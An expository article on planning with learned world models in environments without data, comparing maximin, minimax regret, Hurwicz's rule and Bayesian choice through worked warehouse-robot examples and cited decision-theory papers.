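# Minimax regret and worst-case planning with learned world models when an environment has supplied no data

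## Choosing actions in a partly known environment

A world model is a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what follows from an action. Robots and software agents use such models to compare courses of action before acting, but the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the recordings resemble the place where the agent has to act. For unfamiliar places, decision theory offers rules based on the worst case. Under minimax regret, one of the best known, the agent chooses the course of action whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable result is smallest. It is unclear whether a learned model can supply the information required to apply such a rule.

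In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested navigation software built on a world model and trained entirely in NVIDIA's simulated environments. They ran it on a real warehouse robot in a test hall from which it had no data. The robot reached its goal in every trial across an empty floor, in 83.3% of trials in narrow aisles, in 71.4% with other robots crossing its path, and in 6.7% on a course blocked by parked robots and dollies, for an average of 65.3%. After the team retrained the software in a digital copy of the hall, partly on footage re-rendered to look photographic, the average rose to 91.7%, and success on the blocked course rose to 83.3%. The researchers work for Idealworks and NVIDIA, whose products they were testing. The first tests also combined two changes, a new building and the move from simulation to reality. In a simulated replica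 of the blocked course, the software succeeded in 51.3% of trials without any data from the hall.

Nobody had those percentages before the robot drove. The operator may have to choose between fast and cautious driving before any data from the hall arrive. To apply minimax regret, the operator needs a list of the possible halls, the best achievable result in each, and the result each way of driving would get there. A model without data from the hall can't reliably provide any of these.

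### States, rewards and value

The usual formalism divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state (the positions and speeds of the robot, the shelves, and the forklifts), the agent picks an action (a velocity command), and the environment moves to a next state with some probability. The agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A robot rarely sees the full state, so it must rely on its history, which consists of its observations (such as camera images) and actions so far. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action based on that history.

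The value of a policy π is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything random, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes earlier arrival worth more, so no separate term for speed is needed. If the robot earns 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step, then with γ = 0.99, arriving at step 27 is worth 0.99²⁷, or about 0.76, and arriving at step 41 is worth about 0.66.

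Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. The highest possible value comes from earning 1 at every step, which gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. With that γ, every policy's value lies between 0 and 100 in any environment, even one about which nothing is known. Every policy is therefore within 100 of the best one, so a guarantee of that bound doesn't help in choosing between policies.

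### Chance and ignorance

The operator does not know which of many possible halls is the real one. Rigter and colleagues call this kind of situation an underspecified decision process, meaning an ordinary decision process with some parameters left open. Let θ be one setting of those parameters, such as a particular floor plan and amount of wheel grip, and let Θ be the set of all settings being considered. θ stays fixed for a whole episode and affects how actions change the state. The value of a policy π therefore depends on θ, and is now written V(π, θ).

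In everyday use, "uncertainty" covers both chance within a known environment and ignorance of which environment one is in. For example, a shortcut through a fire door might be worth 90 when the door is open and 20 when it is shut, while a detour is worth 60 either way. If the door is open on a random half of all days, the shortcut is worth 55 on average, so the detour is better. This is chance within a known environment, and the definition of value already averages over it. If instead the door is always open in some halls and always locked in others, and the operator doesn't know which kind of hall this is, the shortcut is worth 90 in one possible environment and 20 in the other. Averaging these values requires a probability for each environment, which a Bayesian would assign but worst-case rules such as minimax regret do not need.

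Observation can also reduce ignorance about an environment, but not randomness in it. Because a policy acts on its history, a robot that sees a locked door once can learn which kind of hall it is in and act differently from then on. In the hall with the random door, seeing the door today doesn't help the robot predict whether it will be locked tomorrow.

### How a world model is built and used

Rigter and colleagues define a world model as an encoder and a latent dynamics model. The encoder compresses the history into a latent state, a short list of numbers meant to hold whatever matters for the future. The latent dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state. One model can serve a family of environments because the history contains clues about θ, and the encoder can map histories from different environments to different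 regions of the latent space.

LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a small, clear example of a learned world model. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. The training data are recordings of camera frames and the actions taken between them, with no rewards or task labels. The encoder turns each frame into a latent state of 192 numbers. The predictor takes the last few latent states and their actions and predicts the next latent state. Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the encoding of the actual next frame. With that objective alone, the encoder could map every frame to the same point, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. A second term in the objective prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution.

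To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a goal image as latent states. It draws many random action sequences, runs each through the predictor for a fixed number of steps, and scores it by the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal state. It then keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The robot carries out only the first few actions before planning again from a new image, because each prediction builds on the previous one and errors accumulate. A common alternative is to train a policy "in imagination", using transitions generated by the model and a reward function supplied by the designer.

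Either way, the quality of the result depends on the predictions. Total variation distance, a standard measure of how wrong they are, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of either one. If the wheels slip on 30% of attempts to brake on a wet floor and the model predicts 10%, the distance is 0.2. It is 0 when the prediction matches the truth, and 1 when the model is certain of grip on a floor where the wheels always slip. Theorems that bound a planner's regret use this distance, but computing it requires the true distribution, which an operator without data doesn't have.

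### Four kinds of missing data

Maes and colleagues allow recordings of any behaviour, expert or exploratory, as long as they sufficiently cover the environment's dynamics. The trained network does not enforce this condition, because it returns an output for every input of the right shape. Training fits the network to the recorded transitions, but its outputs elsewhere are whatever the architecture and fitted weights happen to produce. LeWorldModel returns a single point in latent space without an error estimate. Models that generate video return crisp frames because they were trained to, so the crispness is no evidence that the events shown would happen.

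Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model of 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and studied where its predictions fail. The most extreme case is an environment wholly absent from the training recordings. Given a maze it had never seen, the encoder and decoder could reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from the training set. The encoder had mapped the new scene to the nearest familiar one, so the dynamics model received an ordinary-looking input, with nothing in it to cause unusual behavior. Reconstructed images had a fidelity of 38.3 decibels over ten training tasks and 17.3 over ten unseen tasks; a drop of 20 decibels means about a hundred times the squared pixel error.

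That failure is partly due to the narrow training set. When Hansen and Wang tried an encoder that other developers had trained on far more video, it reproduced the unseen tasks as well as the seen ones. Reproducing a scene's appearance is easier than predicting its dynamics, however, because an accurate image of a floor doesn't show how slippery it is. Their own model was still of some use on the unseen tasks. Planning with a version that sampled its training tasks evenly scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Fine-tuning on 50 expert trajectories per task raised the score to 0.36. All of these results come from simulation, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether they carry over to larger models or real robots.

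Recordings of an environment can also leave parts of it unexplored. Hansen and Wang found that the model's errors were concentrated near the edge of the region the recordings covered. In a Pong game, a predicted ball can jump back into play after a point. Each frame still looks like Pong, and the model builds its next prediction on it. Hansen and Wang could detect much of this error using the model alone. One signal decodes a predicted latent state into a picture, encodes the picture again, and measures how far the result is from the original state. Another repeats a prediction with different random seeds and measures the disagreement. Across 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, the signals' correlation with prediction quality had a magnitude of about 0.8.

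Those sequences were recordings, whereas a planner searches for actions that the model predicts will turn out well. This search can lead it to situations where the model wrongly predicts good outcomes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, raises this as a general problem for confidence estimates, because developers usually check them on held-out data from the training distribution, but the controller then encounters situations outside it. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports that its video model's confidence estimates were well calibrated even on unfamiliar inputs, but the theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution. Low-confidence warnings are worth heeding, but the absence of a warning is weaker evidence that the model is right the further the plan strays from the data.

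Recordings may cover an environment thoroughly and still never show one of the available actions. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, reduces the problem to two environments with actions 0 and 1. The recorded agent always chose action 0, and the outcome was always 0. Action 1 would also have led to 0 in the first environment, but to 1 in the second. The recordings from the two environments are identical, so a model trained on them makes the same prediction for both. If it gives outcome 1 probability p after action 1, its total variation error is p in the first environment and 1−p in the second, so the error is at least ½ in one of them. The model still returns some p, which comes from what it learned about action 0 or from its random initial weights.

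With real networks, the carry-over often means that the model ignores the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among the recordings and measuring how much the prediction error grows. They count actions as ignored when it grows by less than 10%. On the ten unseen tasks, shuffling raised their base model's error by 12%. After fine-tuning on 50 human-played trajectories per task, it raised the error by 142%. Besides thin coverage, the training objective can also cause a model to ignore actions. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* that an objective like LeWorldModel's never requires the latent state to keep the information that distinguishes one action's effects from another's. When they added a training task in which the model must pick out the action taken from plausible alternatives, average planning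 success over five environments and two planners rose from 51.5% to 60.8%.

The remaining gap is the hardest to notice, because the recordings may contain plenty of examples of every situation and every action. It arises when something the model cannot see decided which action the recorded agent took, so the two never varied independently. Yu gives an example that is easy to adapt to the warehouse. A human driver hears over the radio whether the aisles are clear and drives fast if they are and slowly if they aren't, but the log doesn't record what the driver heard. Half the recorded trips are fast and on time, and the other half are slow and late. The robot may be on time because it drives fast, or because the aisles are clear and speed makes no difference. Both explanations produce exactly the same log, but if a planner orders fast driving every day, the robot is always on time under the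 first and on time only half the time under the second.

A world model trained on this log predicts with full confidence that fast trips arrive on time, and held-out trips from the same log confirm it. Ten models trained separately would make the same prediction, and a log a thousand times longer would only increase their confidence. In the second kind of hall, however, the prediction differs from the true distribution by a total variation distance of ½. The log contains no fast trips on days when the radio reported blocked aisles, and a single such trip would show which kind of hall this is.

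## Maximin and minimax regret as rules for choice

The driver's log is consistent with two kinds of hall, with no probability for either. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald published a general rule for choosing in such cases. According to Savage (1972) in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Wald belonged to a school that thought it meaningless to assign a probability to a fixed but unknown fact, so his rule had to work without one. Savage proposed minimax regret as an alternative in 1951.

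### The rules in formulas

Wald's rule, maximin, scores each policy π by its lowest value over the uncertainty set Θ and picks the policy with the highest score:

max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of V(π, θ) ]

Savage's rule first compares each policy with the best one for each environment. The shortfall is the regret:

R(π, θ) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, θ) ] − V(π, θ)

Minimax regret then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

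min over π of [ max over θ in Θ of R(π, θ) ]

Savage wrote "loss" because he thought "regret" was an emotional word that wrongly suggests the person later finds out what they missed. Under the standard definition, a robot that drives slowly has the same regret whether or not anyone learns how driving fast would have turned out. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) shows that the choice can change if regret counts only when the payoff received proves that another action would have been better. In the paper's example, the standard rule picks an action with a maximum regret of 9, while the modified rule picks one whose ordinary maximum regret is 20.

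Maximin and minimax regret choose the same policy whenever the best achievable value is the same in every environment. Regret is then a constant minus the value, so the policy with the highest minimum value also has the lowest maximum regret. According to Savage, Wald regarded such problems as typical, and for a while Savage thought the idea of regret was Wald's.

A Bayesian assigns a probability p(θ) to each environment, called a prior, and maximises expected value:

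max over π of Σ p(θ) V(π, θ)

Minimising expected regret under a prior leads to the same choice as maximising expected value under that prior, as Halpern and Leung (2013) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. Expected regret is the average of the best achievable values minus the policy's expected value, and the first term is the same for every policy.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the best and worst case in 1951. The agent chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

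w · [ max over θ of V(π, θ) ] + (1 − w) · [ min over θ of V(π, θ) ]

Hurwicz's criterion scores an option only by its best and worst outcomes, and it becomes maximin when the weight w on the best outcome is 0. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* sets out the axioms that lead to ignoring everything between these extremes. Suppose one option is worth 2, 2 and 10 in three environments, and another is worth 10, 10 and 2. Each option has the same value in the first two environments, so merging them should make no difference. That leaves (2, 10) and (10, 2), which differ only in how the environments are labelled. The two options must therefore be equally good, although the second is worth 10 in twice as many environments. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to treat some environments as more probable than others, or the way of dividing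 them up as meaningful.

Other rules use a set P of priors. Maxmin expected utility takes the worst expected value over the set, and minimax expected regret takes the worst expected regret:

max over π of [ min over p in P of Σ p(θ) V(π, θ) ]

min over π of [ max over p in P of Σ p(θ) R(π, θ) ]

If P contains a single prior, both rules maximise expected value. If P contains every possible prior, they become maximin and minimax regret, because the worst prior puts all its weight on the worst environment.

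An urn problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why someone might want a set of priors. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. For a $100 prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies that it is less probable. According to *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, a summary of Ellsberg's argument, minimax, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret don't fit them either. Maxmin expected utility does, because it values each bet at the least favourable mix of balls. Red is then worth about $33 and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth about $67 and "red or yellow" about $33.

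### Two policies, then three

Suppose the operator must choose one of two policies and cannot randomize between them. The safe policy, driving slowly, is worth 4 in both possible environments. The bold policy, driving fast, is worth 10 in environment 1, where the aisles are clear, and 2 in environment 2, where they are crowded.

| Policy | Value in 1 | Value in 2 | Lowest value | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 | Maximum regret |
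|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| bold | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Maximin picks the safe policy, which guarantees 4. Minimax regret picks the bold policy, because it falls at most 2 short of the best policy, while the safe policy can fall 6 short.

A Bayesian who gives environment 1 probability p values bold at 2 + 8p, so they pick bold if p is above ¼. By the same arithmetic, Hurwicz's rule picks bold if the weight on the best case is above ¼. If the operator can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.5, maxmin expected utility picks safe, because bold's expected value could be as low as 2.8. Minimax expected regret picks bold, because its expected regret is at most 1.8, compared with 3 for safe. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.2, both rules pick safe.

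Now a detour through a loading yard becomes available. The detour is worth 0 in environment 1, where the yard is locked, and 11 in environment 2, where the yard is open.

| Policy | Value in 1 | Value in 2 | Lowest value | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| bold | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| yard | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

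Safe and bold have the same values as before, but the best achievable value in environment 2 has risen from 4 to 11. This adds 7 to the regret of both policies there, so minimax regret now selects safe instead of bold. The availability of the yard has reversed the choice between the other two, even though the operator doesn't take it. Maximin selects safe in both cases.

### Chernoff's objection

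The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that a rational rule should not behave like this. Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how the existing options rank against each other. Savage compares the switch to a customer who was going to buy chicken or ham, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck.

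Savage accepted that minimax regret can't be a way of finding the best option, but replied that nobody had claimed it was. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for situations where "best" has no workable meaning. Under his sure-thing principle, cases in which two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. He also pointed out that a ranking that satisfies this principle and is consistent across menus practically amounts to having probabilities. Maximin is consistent across menus but violates the sure-thing principle, so Chernoff's objection is a better argument for a prior than for maximin.

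There is also a case for letting the menu matter. Savage suggests reading the rule as a compromise within a group whose members hold different beliefs. Suppose one adviser is certain of environment 1 and another is certain of environment 2. Without the yard, the second adviser expects bold to fall only 2 short of the best available policy. With the yard, the expected shortfall is 9, so it makes sense that the compromise changes. In Savage's version, a banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is available, and settles on duck. This explains the switch for a committee, but an operator deciding alone still needs a reason to measure each policy against the best one.

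Minimax regret can choose differently depending on which options are on the menu. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether the menu should include options that the agent has already passed up. Suppose the robot sets out slowly because the yard was on the menu, and then drives past the turning. Minimax regret still selects the safe option if the yard stays on the menu, but switches to the bold one if the operator removes it, although nobody has learned anything new. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping forgone options on the menu prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives, but this is not enough once information does arrive.

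### What each rule gives up

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studied rules such as maximin and minimax regret through axioms, and *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates and extends its results. The two rules share several axioms. Both rank all options on a given menu, regardless of how the options and environments are labeled, and both rank one option above another if it is better in every environment. A small enough change in payoffs doesn't reverse a strict preference under either rule. Both rank a coin toss between two equally good options at least as high as either option, and duplicating an environment doesn't change either rule's ranking.

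That last axiom rules out treating all environments as equally probable. In the table with two policies, bold beats safe by 6 to 4 on average. If the operator splits environment 2 into four sub-cases with the same values, bold's average falls to 3.6, which is below safe's.

Puppe and Schlag show that, of the rules that satisfy the shared axioms, only maximin also satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak principle about risks the agent can't influence. Only minimax regret satisfies the full version of that principle and a weaker form of independence, which says that adding an option must not change the ranking if, in each environment, some existing option is at least as good. Adding a detour worth (0, 4) would therefore have changed nothing in the table, whereas adding the yard, worth (0, 11), raised the benchmark.

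Maximin can also reverse its choice because of risks outside the agent's control. Suppose that, regardless of the operator's choice, a supervisor takes over with probability ½, and the result is then worth 0 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2. Safe is now worth (2, 7) and bold (5, 6). Maximin switches from safe to bold, although the supervisor's part is the same under both policies. The regrets are half of what they were, (3, 0) for safe and (0, 1) for bold, so minimax regret still picks bold.

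These results require some overlap between the values achievable in different environments. Puppe and Schlag give an example in which every outcome in a bad environment is 0 or 1 and every outcome in a good one is at least 10. Writing each option as its values in the bad and good environments, maximin prefers (1, 10) to (0, 20) because it yields one more unit in the bad environment. A rule that ignored the bad environment would also satisfy the axioms for maximin, but would pick (0, 20). The result for minimax regret requires overlap too, even though minimax regret compares values only within each environment.

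Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, puts several versions of minimax regret into one framework and treats failures of independence from irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. An agent with a single prior never reverses its ranking of safe and bold because of the yard. On this view, a reversal shows that the agent lacks a single prior, which was the starting assumption. This explains the reversal but doesn't make it more attractive to someone who shares Chernoff's intuition. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties that no common rule satisfies together. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions.

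### Why a coin toss can help

Wald and Savage both allowed the agent to choose at random. Suppose only safe and bold are available, and the operator takes bold with probability ¾ and safe with probability ¼. The average regret is ¼ × 6 = 1.5 in environment 1 and ¾ × 2 = 1.5 in environment 2. The maximum regret is therefore 1.5, down from 2 for bold alone. It falls because the two policies have their large regrets in different environments, and the mixture averages their regrets within each environment.

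This works only if the environment doesn't depend on the coin. If an opponent could see the coin before choosing the environment, the expected regret would be ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3, which is worse than choosing bold outright. The guarantee also covers only the average over tosses, so once the coin lands on safe, the operator faces a possible regret of 6. Under a prior, randomising never beats the best single policy, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

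Randomising also weakens the example with the yard. Taking bold with probability 10/19 and the yard with probability 9/19 has a maximum regret of about 4.7, compared with 7 for safe. The mixture is worth about 5.3 in environment 1 and 6.3 in environment 2, so it beats safe in both, and therefore under every prior. Safe was selected only because the operator had to choose a single policy. Once mixtures are available, safe is dominated and so inadmissible under Savage's principle of admissibility.

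Chernoff's objection still applies, though. Suppose the yard is replaced by a reckless policy worth −100 in environment 1, where it wrecks the robot, and 10 in environment 2. The regrets are then (6, 6) for safe, (0, 8) for bold and (110, 0) for reckless. Even when randomizing is allowed, the unique minimax-regret choice is always safe, whereas without the reckless policy it was bold with probability 3/4. Savage shows that such switches typically occur over whole ranges of values.

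### Which rule is too pessimistic?

Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence useless. *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, by Manski, quotes Savage's 1951 description of the rule as "ultra-pessimistic". Savage's book illustrates the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying a new one is worth −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective.

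Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the owner follows it and the ladder is defective, the expected value is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45, which is worse than the −1 from throwing the ladder away. An owner using maximin therefore throws it away whatever the test shows. Even a perfect test would not raise the guaranteed value above −1, so this owner would pay nothing for one. Manski derives the same insensitivity to evidence for a planner who compares a new medical treatment with an established one.

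Under minimax regret, the test result affects the choice. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Following the test reduces these to 0.1 and 0.45, so its maximum regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for always buying a new ladder.

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, denies that this settles the matter. He gives an example in which minimax regret is ultra-pessimistic in Savage's sense but maximin isn't. He also proves that in sequential problems with two final options, for every table of values or regrets with at least three environments, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultra-pessimistic.

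Minimax regret can make information worthless to an agent. For example, suppose policy A has regrets of 6, 0 and 2 in three environments, and policy B has regrets of 0, 6 and 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected regrets of 3, 3 and 1. A test that reveals only whether the agent is in environment 3 doesn't help in environments 1 and 2, so the maximum regret stays at 3. The agent therefore assigns the test no value, however probable environment 3 is.

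This fault is milder than maximin's. If the test is free, the agent can still use it and choose B in environment 3 without raising its maximum regret. A Bayesian who thought environment 1 more probable than environment 2 would choose B with or without the test, and would not pay for it either. A test that revealed the environment exactly would reduce maximum regret to zero, so some evidence is worth paying for unless a single policy is already best in every environment. The owner of the ladder, following maximin, would not pay even for that test.

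Minimax regret ignores data entirely in some problems. Manski cites a result of Stoye's about patients who differ in a continuous measurement, such as weight. Without an assumption about how outcomes at one weight relate to outcomes at another, the rule makes no use of the trial data, because the trial contains practically no one with exactly the next patient's weight.

The rule is also pessimistic in a more ordinary way, since it uses only each policy's largest regret. Bonanno softens it by giving the largest regret a weight α and the smallest a weight 1 − α. In the table with the yard, safe then scores 6 + α, bold 9α and the yard 10α, where lower is better. Safe has the lowest score only if α is above ¾. Below ¾, the operator still chooses bold after the yard is added.

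### The Bayesian's objection to both

Bayesians object to both rules because a far-fetched environment counts as much as a likely one. In his book, first published in 1954, Savage imagines an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Refusing the bet has a regret of 1 if they are, and accepting it has a regret of 1 if they aren't. The minimax-regret choice is therefore to toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although anyone at the time would have thought the bet a bad one.

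Another of Savage's examples concerns estimating an unknown frequency, such as how often wheels slip, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The obvious estimate is the observed share of slips. The minimax estimate moves it towards ½ by a fraction 1/(1 + √n) of the distance after n trials. With 100,000 trials, this lowers the expected penalty by about 0.6% if the true frequency is exactly ½, but raises it by about 3.5% if the true frequency is 0.6 and by about 55% if it is 0.8. The minimax estimate is the better choice only for someone who strongly expects a frequency within about 0.04 of ½.

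Choosing the uncertainty set also requires such judgments. Leaving an environment out has the same effect as giving it probability zero, while including it makes it count fully, however improbable it is. For example, if we add an environment to the table with two policies in which safe is still worth 4 and bold is worth −50, both rules now pick safe.

Defenders of worst-case rules answer that a precise prior can be just as arbitrary. In Halpern and Leung's 2013 example, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one or ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, while going back is worth 0 in either case. Checking first is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. With equal probabilities, checking has the highest expected value. Raising the probability of one broken cupcake by one percentage point makes continuing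 best, and lowering it by one point makes going back best. Minimax regret selects checking without needing the probabilities, because checking has a regret of 4,999 in both cases, compared with a maximum of 10,000 for each of the other two options.

Halpern and Leung then add weights that let this robot learn. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the weight multiplies its expected regret. Suppose a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This report is less likely if ten cupcakes are broken, so the weight of that hypothesis drops to about 0.39. The weighted maximum regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. Without weights, the robot would update each hypothesis separately and still take both as seriously as before.

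Savage eventually sided with the Bayesians, and in the 1971 preface to the second edition he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. The book still contains a limited defence of minimax regret. If the maximum regret is small, a person unsure of their own probabilities can accept it, because they know the most they can lose and a critic's favourite option may risk far more. Savage thought such cases were common because the burden of observation is often small relative to what is at stake, and a few observations can reduce the maximum regret. The operator who has to choose before any data from the hall arrive can't count on that reduction.

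## When maximum regret is infinite or the same for every policy

Four different problems can make maximum regret unusable in an unknown environment, and they call for different remedies. The operator may not have said which environments are possible, so there is nothing to take a maximum over. Regret may grow without limit across the possible environments, which makes the maximum infinite for every policy. The maximum may be finite but nearly the same for every policy, so it can't guide a choice between them. Or it may be finite and differ between policies, but the agent has no way to calculate it.

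### Saying which environments are possible

In Wald's framework, as *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes it, the planner starts by listing the states of the world he considers possible. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) likewise defines regret only for a planner who has specified such a list. Without the list, maximum regret is undefined because there is no set of states over which to take the maximum.

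A learned world model doesn't supply the list of possible environments. LeWorldModel returns one prediction for each recent history and action, so one such model describes a single environment. If the operator treats that environment as the whole uncertainty set, the policy that is best according to the model has a maximum regret of 0, however wrong the model is. Training ten models on the log of the driver with the radio doesn't help, because their predictions would agree. Someone has to decide which other environments to include, because the recordings don't determine that.

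A largest regret can also fail to exist for a technical reason, which is harmless because maximum regret can be defined as the supremum, the smallest number that no regret exceeds. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2026) studies a choice between two medical treatments whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If outcomes can get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 without reaching them, regret in this problem can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. There is then no largest regret, but the supremum is 1.

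### A bet without limits

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse a bet that pays θ, and it knows only that θ is a real number. Refusing pays 0. A policy accepts the bet with probability q.

If θ is positive, the best policy accepts and gets θ, while an agent that accepts with probability q expects qθ, so its regret is (1 − q)θ. If θ is negative, the best policy refuses, and the agent's regret is q|θ|. The first regret grows without limit unless q is 1, and the second unless q is 0, so every policy has infinite maximum regret, including every random one. Policies with the same maximum regret can still differ in a given environment. At θ = −1,000, for example, refusing has no regret and accepting has a regret of 1,000.

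If θ lies between −B and B, the maximum regret is finite and depends on the policy. It is the larger of (1 − q)B and qB, which is smallest at q = ½. The agent should therefore toss a fair coin, which gives a maximum regret of B/2.

The coin toss is the answer for every B only because the limits −B and B are equally far from zero. If θ lies between −A and B, the regrets at the two limits are equal when the agent accepts with probability q = B/(A + B), and the maximum regret is AB/(A + B). For a bet that can lose at most 100 and win at most 900, the agent should accept with probability 0.9, for a maximum regret of 90. The operator therefore can't justify a coin toss by saying only that θ can be any real number, because that leaves the ratio of the limits unspecified.

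One measurement is enough to make maximum regret finite, even with no limit on θ. Suppose the agent sees θ plus a normally distributed error with a known standard deviation σ, and accepts if the reading is positive. The reading almost never has the wrong sign when |θ| is large compared with σ, and a mistake causes little regret when |θ| is small. Expected regret is highest when |θ| is about 0.75σ, where it is about 0.17σ. The measurement only helps if it comes from the environment where the agent has to act, and the operator has no such measurement.

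Regret is always finite when rewards are bounded and discounted. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, regret can't exceed 100, whatever the uncertainty set, so it is false to call maximum regret "infinite" and imprecise to call it "undefined". Without discounting, regret can be infinite under some common rewards, such as −1 for every step until a robot reaches its goal. A robot that stays stuck in a corner then has a value of minus infinity, and its regret is infinite in any hall where it could have reached the goal. With γ = 0.99, the same robot's regret is at most 100.

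### One bay in 1,024

Maximum regret can be finite and still be useless for choosing a policy. Suppose the robot passes ten junctions, turns left or right at each, and ends at one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 loading bays. One bay gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The uncertainty set contains 1,024 environments, each with the reward at a different bay.

In a single attempt, a deterministic policy reaches one bay. Its regret is 1 in each of the 1,023 environments where the prize is in a different bay, so its maximum regret is 1. A random policy's probabilities of reaching each bay add up to 1, so the least likely bay has a probability of at most 1/1,024. The regret when the prize is in that bay is therefore at least 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999. Tossing a fair coin at every junction achieves exactly this lower bound. This is the minimax-regret policy, but its maximum regret is only about a thousandth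 of the prize lower than the worst policy's.

Maximin also selects the coin tosses, because the best achievable value is 1 in every environment. But if we add one environment in which no bay gives a reward, every policy has a lowest value of 0, and maximin ranks them all equally. Minimax regret still selects the coin tosses, because every policy has a regret of 0 in the new environment. Guggenberger and colleagues say researchers often adopt minimax regret for treatment choice because of this weakness in maximin.

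Maximum regret differs between policies when the robot can make repeated attempts. If it returns to the start after each attempt, earns 1 every time it reaches the right bay, and remembers which bays it has tried, it can visit new bays until it finds the right one and then keep returning there. Searching in random order gives an expected 511.5 failures before the first success, whichever bay is right, and no policy has a lower maximum. With a fixed search order, the right bay may come last, after 1,023 failures. The table shows maximum regret per attempt.

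| Attempts | Same bay every time | New coin tosses every time | Search in fixed order | Search in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.951 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

With enough attempts, maximum regret separates policies that learn from policies that don't. With 100 attempts it barely does.

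The number of bays matters less than how much the robot learns from each failure. In the example so far, a failed attempt rules out one bay. Suppose instead that after each failure the robot learns which of its turns was the first wrong one, then corrects it and tries again. If it chooses its initial turns by coin toss, five are wrong on average, and each causes one failed attempt. The expected number of failures drops from 511.5 to 5, and maximum regret over 100 attempts is 0.05 per attempt. The operator would have to know in advance that failures reveal the first wrong turn, which is an assumption about the uncertainty set.

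More data don't always break a tie in maximum regret. Guggenberger and colleagues consider a decision maker who judges a policy by the median or another quantile of its outcomes instead of the expected value. Suppose one route always earns 0, and the other earns 1 on three days out of four and 0 on the rest, so its median is 1. Choosing the route by coin toss earns 1 on only 37.5% of days, so its median is 0 and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

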